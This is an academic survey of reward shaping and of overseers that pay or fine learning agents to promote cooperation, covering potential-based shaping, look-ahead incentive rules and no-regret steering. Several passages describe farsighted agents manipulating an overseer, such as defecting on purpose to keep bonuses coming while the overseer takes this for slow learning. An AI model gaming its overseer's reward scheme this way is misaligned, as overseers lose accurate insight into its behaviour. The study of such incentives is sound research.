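*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examines what happens when an episode stops after $N$ steps in a state whose potential is not zero. The shaping rewards then add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions help determine $s_N$. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between a final state with reward 0 and potential 1000 and one with reward 100 and potential 10. Leaving out $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both, the shaped returns are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worse state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

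Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. That only shifts the problem back one step, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state. The problem is fixed if designers set the final state's potential to zero and still give the shaping reward for reaching it. This last reward cancels the shaping reward the agent has already accumulated.

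The rule also applies when the software cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats this point. It is easy to miss because the state at the cut-off may be an ordinary one in the middle of the task. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) observes that the potential then depends on time as well as on the state, which Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials permits.

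Grześ used the six-state coordination game to show that the same mistake can create a new equilibrium. Suppose each episode ends after two moves, in $s_4$ (match), $s_5$ (mismatch) or $s_6$ (safe), and only $s_5$ has a nonzero potential. If that potential is large enough, a mismatch becomes an equilibrium. For example, with a potential of 30 and no discounting, a mismatch earns −10 + 30 = 20, while matching earns 10 and playing safe earns 9.

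The original equilibria disappear as well. When the agents' actions match, either agent can gain 10 by switching. Playing safe is not an equilibrium either, because agent 1 could go to $s_2$ and choose at random, which earns 15 on average whatever its partner does. Lu and colleagues had required the potential to be zero at the end, but Grześ notes that they did not justify this condition.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode restores the guarantee, but if the only reward is for reaching a goal, all episodes that miss it then earn the same total, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

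Grześ found a similar conflict in R-max, a method in which the agent builds a model of its environment and plans within it. R-max treats every state the agent has too little data about as the end of the plan, with the highest possible value. If these unknown states have potential zero, even an informative potential function has no effect on where the agent explores. Grześ proved that unknown states can have any non-negative potential without breaking R-max's own guarantees, as long as the task's real end states keep a potential of zero.

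### Potentials that depend on actions

Advice is often about actions, such as which way to turn at a junction. The natural extension is a potential for each pair of state and action, with the shaping reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, and the agent chooses $a_0$.

Letting the potential depend on actions removes the restriction that made potential-based shaping safe. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a potential for states can't change the incentives, but a potential for actions can. If cooperating has potential −2 and defecting has potential 0, each agent receives a bonus of 2 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 5 and defecting earns 4. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is always the better choice. An overseer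 can write any bonus for an action as a potential of this kind.

A learner can undo the change by adding $\Phi(s,a)$ back to its estimates when it compares actions. A programmer can build this into a learner, but an overseer that controls only the rewards can't. An agent that tries to maximize its total reward also has no reason to ignore a reward it receives.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to make the extra step unnecessary. They started from a practical difficulty. If an expert gives a recommended action potential 1 and everything else 0, without discounting the agent receives a penalty of 1 for taking it, because the potential falls back to 0 on the next move. The expert would prefer to specify a reward $R^\dagger(s,a)$ directly and let the method find a suitable potential.

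Their method learns the potential alongside the task, as a second set of long-run estimates for the negated advice, $-R^\dagger$. Once these estimates settle, they satisfy, on average,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a'),$$

and rearranging gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$. The shaping reward therefore equals the expert's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the only leftover was the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$, so that if all potentials started at zero, there would be nothing to add back.

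One test used a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one and the advice rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time, because it found a loop that kept earning the bonus. The agent with learned potentials reached the goal faster than one without advice. It also did best at balancing a pole on a cart.

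In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in the argument. When an agent chooses an action at time $t$, the shaping term that remains is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the negative of the current potential. Starting the potentials at zero does not help, because they have moved away from zero by then. Once they have settled, $-\Phi_t(s,a)$ is the discounted advice the agent can expect to collect from then on. The agent's comparison of actions then includes this future advice, just as it would if the expert added the bonus directly to the reward.

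Behboudian and colleagues confirmed that good advice speeds up learning with the 2015 method, but they also found that advice could make agents settle on a worse strategy. The original experiments had not tested for this. Adding the current potential back restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. This may be because the correction removes the preference that the shaping added to each decision.

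Without changing the rewards, their alternative biases the agent's choice of actions toward the advice early in training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, agents trained this way learned faster with useful advice and still found the best strategy when the advice was misleading. The method requires access to the agent's decision rule, which an overseer of independent agents may not have.

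Wang and colleagues still cite the 2015 claim as showing that potential-based shaping can safely embed arbitrary rewards. Their own method, which gives robots potentials based on their judged contributions, avoids this particular error because the potentials depend on the state and the time, not on the agent's next action.

### Potentials that respond to behaviour

Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials still cancel within an episode, even if the overseer raises a state's potential in response to an agent's action two moves earlier. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains how the software can accidentally break this cancellation. Many learners store past moves and train on them repeatedly. Suppose an agent moved from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 10, earning a bonus of 5 without discounting, and the second state's potential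 later rises to 14. If the software updates only the arrival term of the stored move, the bonus becomes 9, and no later move offsets the extra 4. Updating both terms avoids this, although the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every revision.

The review also warns that when potentials depend on the learner's estimates or current strategy, invariance in the original task "does not follow and should not be claimed". The guarantee would then apply to a larger process that includes the learner.

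A simple example shows how such a dependence can change what an agent wants. The calculation doesn't come from a published source, but it only extends Devlin and Kudenko's sum to an agent that cares about more than one episode. Let $U_k$ be the agent's total from the game itself in episode $k$, and let $\Phi_k(s_0)$ be the starting potential in that episode. If the agent gives each episode $\delta$ times the weight of the one before, its overall total is

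$$\sum_{k}\delta^k\bigl[U_k - \Phi_k(s_0)\bigr] = \sum_k \delta^k U_k - \sum_k \delta^k\Phi_k(s_0).$$

The overseer sets the starting potential before each episode begins, so a naive learner that considers one episode at a time can ignore the second sum. A farsighted agent has to account for that sum if its current behaviour affects later starting potentials.

Suppose each episode is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The overseer sets the starting potential to 2 after a round in which both agents cooperated and to 0 after any other round. This rule is plausible because a common recommendation is to use a state's value as its potential. The start of a round is worth 3 to a pair that cooperates and 1 to a pair that defects, so an overseer that kept its estimates up to date would raise the potential by 2 once the agents began to cooperate.

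Each agent then loses 2 at the start of every round that follows mutual cooperation. A pair that always cooperates earns 3 in the first round and 3 − 2 = 1 in each later round, which is what a pair of defectors earns. Without shaping, patient agents can sustain cooperation. With this rule, cooperating forever is worth $3+\delta/(1-\delta)$, while defecting now and in every later round is worth at least $4+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Permanent cooperation is therefore no longer an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. The overseer has made cooperation unprofitable by assigning value to it, even though the bonuses never change the best action within any single round.

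The repair is to hold the starting potential constant, for example at zero. The second sum is then a fixed number that no agent can affect. The overseer can still revise the potentials of all states that occur only later in an episode, provided each episode still ends at potential zero. If episodes can start in several states and the agents' earlier behaviour influences which one the next episode starts in, all of those states need the same potential. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves the overseer nothing to revise, because the starting state is the only state.

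*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) studies the closest published problem, for a single agent. The potential can depend on the agent's entire training history, for example on the number of different states it has visited since training began. This history continues when an episode restarts, so the potential at the end of one episode cancels against the potential at the start of the next, and only the first potential remains over the whole of training. The paper proves that a learning procedure that is optimal with such bonuses is also optimal without them, if success is measured by the reward earned over all of training.

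For an ordinary learner that looks for the best strategy within an episode, carrying the potential over between episodes creates a new leftover, since an episode can begin at one potential and end at another. Lidayan and colleagues showed that this does no lasting harm if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, because its increases must eventually become too small to matter. Starting every episode at the same potential and ending it at zero works for both kinds of agent, but it rules out bonuses that build up across episodes.

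Even with the repair in place, a farsighted agent may have a reason to influence the overseer. Suppose two agents must coordinate on one of two options, and the first prefers option $a$. It could keep choosing $a$ for a few episodes so that the overseer raises the potential of the states that lead to $a$. Its partner may then learn to choose $a$ sooner. The first agent's own shaping rewards still cancel, but it gains from its partner's change in behavior.

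Bonuses that leave every equilibrium in place can still matter to an agent that tries to shape how the others learn. The invariance proof doesn't rule this out, because it compares one agent's strategies while holding the other agents' strategies fixed. Agents that are still learning adjust their strategies to the rewards they receive, including the overseer's bonuses.

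## An overseer that looks one learning step ahead

Potential-based bonuses can't produce cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because they leave defection as the best choice. To get cooperation there, an overseer has to change the incentives with payments that work on agents whose behaviour is still changing. In 2018, Baumann and colleagues proposed a way for an overseer to learn these payments. After each round, the overseer gives every agent a reward or a fine that depends on what the agents did, and it adjusts its payment rule by predicting the agents' next learning step.

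The overseer tries to maximise welfare, the sum of what the agents earn from the game itself, without the payments. Each payment arrives after the agents have acted, so it can affect welfare only in later rounds, by changing what the agents learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner in the overseer's place would try out payments and keep those that led to higher welfare, but it would get little useful feedback because it ignores the agents' learning.

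### Deriving the rule

Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s parameters and $\theta_p$ the overseer's. Agent $i$ expects $V_i$ from the game and $V_i^p$ from the overseer, and welfare is $V = \sum_i V_i$. Each agent is a naive learner that follows the gradient of its total reward:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i\nabla_i\bigl(V_i + V_i^p\bigr).$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the agent's step size and $\nabla_i$ the gradient with respect to $\theta_i$. Let $\boldsymbol\theta$ stand for the parameters of all the agents together. The overseer wants to maximise welfare after these steps. If the steps are small, a first-order expansion gives

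$$V(\boldsymbol\theta+\Delta\boldsymbol\theta) \approx V(\boldsymbol\theta) + \sum_i \nabla_i V\cdot\Delta\theta_i.$$

The overseer now differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. With the agents' behaviour held fixed, the payments have no effect on what the game pays, so $V$, $\nabla_i V$ and $\nabla_i V_i$ do not depend on $\theta_p$. Only the payment part of each agent's step does, which leaves

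$$\nabla_p V(\boldsymbol\theta+\Delta\boldsymbol\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta_i\bigl(\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^p\bigr)^{T}\,\nabla_i V.$$

The overseer takes a step in this direction. The factor $\nabla_p\nabla_i V_i^p$ measures how changing the payment rule would change the agent's incentive, and $\nabla_i V$ measures how changing the agent's behaviour would change welfare. The idea of looking one learning step ahead comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, in which an agent does this for its own benefit.

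In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability $q$, and the overseer pays a bonus $b$ for each act of cooperation. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does, so it raises welfare by 2. In the experiments, each agent has one parameter $\theta$, with $q = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, so $q$ changes at the rate $q(1-q)$ as $\theta$ changes. The agent's step is then $\eta\,q(1-q)(b-1)$, and it changes welfare by about

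$$2\eta\,[q(1-q)]^2\,(b-1).$$

This expression grows with $b$, so the overseer keeps raising the bonus. The agents still drift toward defection while the bonus is below 1, though more slowly, and turn toward cooperation once it exceeds 1. The size of the overseer's step depends on how settled the agents are. The step is about 360 times as large with $q = 0.25$ as with $q = 0.01$, so an overseer that starts after the agents have learned to defect will adjust the bonus very slowly.

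### Switching the overseer off

Baumann and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of learners in three games. The first two payoff columns below are for an agent that cooperates, and the last two are for one that defects.

| Game | Cooperate with a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
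| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The Stag Hunt payoffs differ from those in the background section, but a naive learner still moves toward stag only if its partner hunts stag more than half the time. In Chicken, an agent gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator but loses 1 by defecting against a defector. In the terms used earlier, Chicken has greed but no fear.

Each agent began with a 0.25 probability of cooperating, and each pair played 4,000 one-round episodes. The overseer could raise or lower an agent's reward by at most 3 each round. Baumann and colleagues then switched the overseer off and let the agents learn for another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

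| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the overseer | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The overseer got the agents to cooperate in all three games, but cooperation lasted only where it was an equilibrium without payments. In the Stag Hunt, the agents' probability of hunting stag started below one half, and without the overseer they would have ended up hunting hare. Once the overseer had moved them past one half, the game's own rewards favored stag, and mutual cooperation even rose slightly after the payments stopped.

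In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to defect again once the payments stopped. Mutual cooperation almost vanished, but average welfare was still 2.60, compared with 2.02 for pairs that never had an overseer. In some runs, therefore, one agent must have kept cooperating part of the time after its partner had started defecting.

Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either, but the incentive to leave it is weaker. Defecting earns more than cooperating only while the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so it becomes less attractive as the agents begin to defect. The 53.8% figure has a standard deviation of 29.4 points across runs and probably averages over pairs at different stages of a slow decline. The overseer also has the least to gain in Chicken. If one agent cooperates and the other defects, they earn 5.5 in total, against 6 for mutual cooperation,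 and pairs without an overseer already reached 5.44.

### Why the payments shrink

The overseer's objective also includes a small penalty on payments, whether bonuses or fines. A bonus of 2 for cooperating and a fine of 2 for defecting change an agent's incentive equally, but the bonus applies only when the agent cooperates and the fine only when it defects. If the agent cooperates a quarter of the time, the bonus averages 0.5 per round and the fine 1.5. At 99% cooperation, the bonus averages 1.98 and the fine 0.02.

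In the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the overseer learned to make this switch. It first rewarded cooperation, and once the agents cooperated reliably, it fined defection instead. The payments approached zero as defection became rare, but the switch-off test shows that the overseer was still needed.

### Redistribution and estimated values

Baumann and colleagues also tried an overseer that could only move rewards from one agent to the other, and one that had to estimate the expected rewards and their gradients from samples of play. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, with the average payments per round in brackets.

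| Overseer | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, exact values | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Redistribution only, exact values | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Unrestricted, estimated values | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

Redistribution worked well in Chicken, where the overseer mainly has to prevent outcomes with a single defector. For the Stag Hunt, Baumann and colleagues suggest that the most effective intervention would make joint stag hunting more attractive and joint hare hunting less so, which redistribution can't do. Redistribution can still make hunting stag the better choice whatever the partner does, if a lone hare hunter must give its partner more than 1. The result of 69.2% has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which matches seven runs near 99% and three near zero. So the overseer probably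 found good transfers in most runs and failed completely in the others.

The first-order expansion may be part of the reason. In this version of the Stag Hunt, two hare hunters earn 2 in total, and if one switches to stag, the pair still earns 0 + 2 = 2. The rule adds up the effects of the two agents' steps separately, so when both agents almost always hunt hare, its estimated gain from moving either one toward stag is close to zero. An unrestricted overseer has the same difficulty, but it can pay 3 for stag and fine 3 for hare. This gives both agents an incentive twice as strong as redistribution allows, which may get them past one half in time.

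Having to estimate the values worsened the results more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the overseer gave out about four times as much extra reward, and the agents cooperated much less. The results worsened least in the Stag Hunt, perhaps because imprecise rewards are enough when the good outcome is already an equilibrium. With exact values, the method also worked in a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten agents.

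### What the overseer has to know

The derivation assumes that the agents learn by gradient steps and that the overseer knows their parameters and step sizes. Later guarantees for no-regret learners do not require this knowledge. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reasons to conceal their inner workings, and suggest inferring an agent's parameters by finding the values that make its observed actions most likely. This can reveal how an agent behaves now, but the overseer still needs to know how the agent will learn.

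The method also assumes that the agents don't model the overseer. Suppose the overseer adds 2 to an agent's reward for each act of cooperation until the agents cooperate reliably, and then replaces this bonus with a penalty for defection. Two cooperating agents each earn 5 per round at first and 3 later. A naive learner doesn't anticipate the drop, but a farsighted agent might defect often enough to keep the bonuses coming, and the overseer would mistake this for slow learning.

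The overseer had difficulty even with naive learners when the game had states. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the rule to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a three-by-three grid. Each coin earns its collector 1, but if it has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two agents that take every coin therefore earn nothing on average. The overseer had full access to the state, the actions and the learners' exact value functions. After 250,000 episodes, average welfare was above zero, but it varied greatly across the five runs, and in one run an agent did much worse than it would have without any cooperation. Baumann called these "mixed results" and described the training as brittle. One possible explanation is that the overseer had learned to reward or punish collecting coins whatever their colour.

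### Waiting until the agents have learned

An overseer can also wait for the agents to take their next learning step instead of predicting it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, did this without a separate overseer. Each agent plays the game and also learns a rule for giving the others incentives (extra reward), which it uses to increase its own reward. The agents play an episode, learn from the rewards and incentives they received, and play again. Each agent then calculates how the incentives it gave changed the recipients' parameters, and how those changes affected its own reward in the new episode. It adjusts its rule to increase that reward, minus a penalty for the incentives it gave.

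In their Escape Room game, one agent can leave through a door for a reward of 10, but only if another pulls a lever, and every move carries a penalty of 1. Ordinary learners never solved the game. Agents that could reward one another, but treated giving rewards as just another action, solved it only in some runs, because the benefit of giving a reward appears only in later episodes. With the new method, pairs came close to the maximum joint reward of 9. In Cleanup, a larger game about a polluted river and an orchard, one agent learned to clean the river while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. The picker at first rewarded successful cleaning more than failed attempts, but late in training it also rewarded attempts that missed the waste, perhaps because the cleaner had stopped making that mistake.

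Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When only one agent could pay, it defected and paid an ordinary learner to cooperate with it. In this version of the game, mutual defection gives each agent −2, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0. A payment just above 1 therefore makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. The recipient ends up with about −2, no better than under mutual defection, and nearly all the benefit goes to the payer.

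Baumann and colleagues gave their overseer the sum of all rewards as its objective, but an overseer that maximises its own income could use the same mathematics to exploit the agents, so someone has to choose a fair objective. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation. They also point out that as the payments change, the game's equilibria keep changing while the agents are still learning, a process for which there was little theory.

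### Looking over a whole course of learning

Looking one learning step ahead may not be enough, because a payment can have little effect at first and a large one after fifty steps, or the reverse. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) therefore trained an overseer on complete learning runs. In an inner loop, new agents with random starting strategies learn while the overseer's rule stays fixed. In an outer loop, the overseer changes its rule to improve its total result over the inner loop, and then faces new learners.

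If the overseer can see inside the agents, it can calculate this change by differentiating through all their learning steps. Otherwise, it can run many inner loops with slightly different rules and move toward those that did best. Balaguer and colleagues used 256 variations at a time. This second method takes a lot of computation, but the overseer doesn't need to know how the agents learn.

They tried both versions on twelve matrix games. In these tests the trained agent was a player and maximised its own reward, so it was closer to an opponent shaper than to an overseer. It did as well as the best alternative in eleven of the games and better than every alternative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including one that looked ahead a single step.

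A test with a real overseer used four agents with unequal budgets. Each agent chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the overseer divided the proceeds. With an equal split, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.4, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Welfare was higher under the trained overseer than when the fund was divided equally, randomly or by either of two proportional rules.

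It also did better with people. Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four, who played ten rounds under each rule they faced, for real money. The overseer had learned only from simulated agents, so this is good evidence that its rule didn't depend on one exact learning algorithm. But the researchers removed 39% of the responses, which were random moves that stood in for participants who had dropped out. If people left more often under some rules than under others, this could bias the comparison.

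Holding the rule fixed while the agents learn also removes a reason for them to manipulate it. Agents can't change the rule within an inner loop, and new agents replace them before the next revision. A tax authority can't replace its taxpayers each time it changes the tax code, so people who expect to live under the next code may try to influence it through how they behave now.

### Predicting people and language models

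More recent overseers often replace the assumed gradient step with a learned model of behaviour. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained neural networks to imitate people in a game about a shared resource, then trained an overseer on these imitations and tested it on new players. The overseer decided how much of the resource each of four players received, and the players decided how much to return. Players kept about 150% more in total than under the best of three simple rules, and shared it more equally. The overseer cut off players who returned too little, but usually only briefly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, extended the approach to agents with hidden skills and preferences, which the overseer infers from their behaviour. In their model,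 each agent responds to the current rule in a fixed way and does not try to influence later rules.

Language-model agents need this kind of prediction too, unless someone is training them during the game. A deployed model can read about a new payment and respond at once, without changing its parameters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six such models consistently defected in one-round social dilemmas. Contracts, in which the players agree on payments that depend on their actions, were one of the two most effective remedies. Like the restricted overseer of Baumann and colleagues, these contracts only redistribute rewards, but the players agree to them in advance and no overseer learns.

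In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested directly whether models respond to a change in their own payoff. A model could keep a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and a further $k$ to find out about a danger to another agent. Finding out was worth 1 to the team, and the model received a share $\alpha$ of this. Helping therefore increased the model's own payoff only if $\alpha$ was above $0.35 + k$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this boundary and always helped when it was just above, so an overseer could predict its response from the payoffs alone.

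Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping paid it less, although it always identified which action paid more. Raising its share had little effect, so an overseer that paid it to help would mostly waste the money. But in the full game, where both agents made their own choices, the same model almost entirely stopped helping once the cost reached 0.15. Malenfant's results suggest that an overseer can't assume a model will respond to payments the same way in different settings.

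Penalties may also fail. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found in *Guardrails Between Agents* that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents did not change the sanctioned agents' behaviour. However, the study used a single model and tested a protocol that the researchers had designed themselves.

Some researchers have used a language model as the overseer. In *LLM Economist* (2025), both the tax planner and the workers reason in ordinary language. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned overseer adds rules to the players' instructions and changes how they communicate, but it can't change their payoffs. Neither overseer calculates the agents' next gradient step. Garcia Segura and colleagues' small language models learned by gradient steps, so Baumann's rule could in principle apply to them. However, the agent that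 shaped their learning was another player maximising its own reward.

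## Paying no-regret learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

The overseer of Baumann and colleagues predicts each agent's next learning step, so it has to know how the agents learn. An overseer can bring agents to a particular equilibrium while assuming only that they are no-regret learners, using payments that shrink toward zero on average. These payments build on an older result about agents that don't learn.

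### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2004) studies an overseer that can influence agents only by promising payments that depend on what they do. It can't change the game's rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, but the agents trust it to keep its word. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. The fast provider is worth 6 to an agent that has it to itself, and the slow one is worth 4. If both agents choose the same provider, they each get half its value. To keep them apart, the overseer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one.

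| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3 + 10, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + 10 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different providers, and the overseer owes nothing.

The argument assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Under this assumption, Monderer and Tennenholtz worked out the lowest price at which an overseer can bring about a chosen outcome $z$:

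$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\bigr].$$

Each term is the most that agent $i$ could gain if it alone departed from $z$. The overseer has to pay this amount even when every agent complies, but the payments it promises for other outcomes cost nothing because those outcomes don't occur. The price is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the games from the background section, it is 2 per round for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for a joint stag hunt.

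### The payment rule

Learning agents may keep using a dominated strategy for a while, and they may never give up one that does as well as the alternative in the situations they meet. Zhang and colleagues, in a 2023 paper revised in March 2026, adapt the promises to such agents. The agents play the same game for $T$ rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The overseer knows the game and a function $R(T)$ that bounds every agent's regret and grows more slowly than $T$. Its target is an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. As $T$ grows, the overseer's average payment per round must approach zero, and the share of rounds that end in the target outcome must approach one.

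For a game with a single move, an agent that departs from its target action gets no payment. An agent that plays its target action gets

$$p_i = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if all the others play theirs,}\\ \alpha + 1 & \text{if at least one of them does not.}\end{cases}$$

The payment of 1 compensates an agent that complies while others don't. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so no other action can beat the target action by more than 1, and the payment always covers the difference. With the small bonus $\alpha$ added to break ties, the target action is better than any other by at least $\alpha$, whatever the other agents do.

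Dividing the Stag Hunt payoffs by 4 brings them into the required range. If the target is for both agents to hunt stag, an agent's total reward is as follows.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | $1 + \alpha$ | $0 + 1 + \alpha$ |
| Hunt hare | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Hunting stag is better by $0.25+\alpha$ in the first column and by $0.75+\alpha$ in the second, so it is strictly dominant. Once both agents hunt stag, each receives only the bonus.

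### How quickly the agents reach the target

The proof compares the payoff an agent loses by departing from its target action with the upper bound on its regret. Let $\bar\delta_i$ be the average probability, over the $T$ rounds, that agent $i$ departs from its target action. Each departure lowers its payoff by at least $\alpha$, so it would have earned at least $\alpha T\bar\delta_i$ more by always playing the target action, and its regret is at least this large.

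Zhang and colleagues divide regret by $P+1$ before comparing it with $R(T)$, where $P$ is the largest possible payment. Here $P = 1+\alpha$, which is at most 2, so the undivided regret is at most $3R(T)$. They use a factor of 4, which leaves some room. Adding up over $n$ agents gives

$$\sum_i \bar\delta_i \le \frac{4nR(T)}{\alpha T} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

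The agents miss the target outcome only if at least one of them departs, so on average they miss it in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of rounds. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from the target by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes. This counts each miss twice, once for the outcome that should have occurred and once for the one that did, so the distance is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. The average payment to an agent is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon/\alpha$, where the first term is the bonus and the second is compensation for other agents' departures. A smaller bonus costs less but gives the agents a weaker reason to comply. With $\alpha = \sqrt\varepsilon$, both bounds equal $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

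For two agents whose regret is at most $\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt T$, so the bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.057 after a hundred million. It shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it by a factor of only about three. But total payments can keep growing. On a scale where the highest payoff in a round is 1, the bound allows payments to each agent of up to about 179,000 over a million rounds and 5.7 million over a hundred million.

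The bound has to cover games in which the target action only ties with another, but in the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is better by at least 0.25 even without the bonus. If the overseer sets $\alpha$ to zero, the same argument with this margin limits the average payment to 0.008 per agent after a million rounds.

### Why no fixed total is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total of payments is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners, so an overseer cannot always pay a fixed sum early on and then stop. In the switch-off test of Baumann and colleagues, however, naive learners kept hunting stag after the payments ended.

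Consider a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both agents choose A and one where both choose B. The overseer wants them to choose B. Suppose it can spend 100 in total, and the agents' regret may grow to $2\sqrt T$. For the first 10,000 rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with the payments included, so they build up no regret. After that, they both choose A whenever this is an equilibrium under the payments on offer. When it isn't, the overseer must be offering a substantial payment, and the agents play to collect more than 1/2 between them.

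They can do this at most 200 times before the money runs out. The regret from those rounds stays within the limit, because $2\sqrt T$ reaches 200 by round 10,000. The agents therefore choose A in all but 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts. Real learners are unlikely to behave like this, but doing so would meet the no-regret standard, which is all the overseer has assumed about them.

### When the overseer sees only the path of play

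In a game with several moves, a strategy specifies what an agent would do at every decision point, including points that play never reaches. Zhang and colleagues show that an overseer who sees these full strategies can still steer the agents at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, with no payment above 3. But an overseer usually sees only the moves the agents make, and can pay only for those.

Zhang and colleagues use a larger Stag Hunt to show that, in this setting, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game. In each round, either one of $n$ agents hunts alone or the whole group hunts together, with all $n+1$ cases equally likely. Agents choose stag or hare without knowing which case they are in. A lone hunter gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. In a group hunt, the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt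 ends and everyone gets 0. Everyone choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing hare.

Suppose everyone chooses hare. An agent that switches to stag loses 1/2 whenever it hunts alone, and the overseer has to make up for this loss. Paying lone stag hunters would work, but lone hunts continue after everyone has switched, so the overseer would have to keep paying. If it stopped, the agents in the proof would go back to hare. The only other option is to pay an agent that opens a group hunt with stag and sees the next agent choose hare. An agent opens a group hunt only $1/n$ as often as it hunts alone, so the payment has to exceed $n/2$. With 100 agents, the overseer must promise more than 50 in a game whose highest payoff is 1.

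Steering becomes possible again if the promised payments can grow with the number of rounds $T$. The overseer pays every agent $\alpha$ if all of them comply. If some don't, it pays a large amount $P$ to each agent that does. With regret of order $\sqrt T$, $P$ grows as $T^{1/8}$ and $\alpha$ shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$.

The proof is harder than before because these payments don't make the target dominant. Each agent has the right incentives only once the others mostly comply. The large payment $P$ solves this problem because it goes to any agent that complies while another departs, so agents rarely depart together. Each therefore faces nearly the same incentives as if all the others complied.

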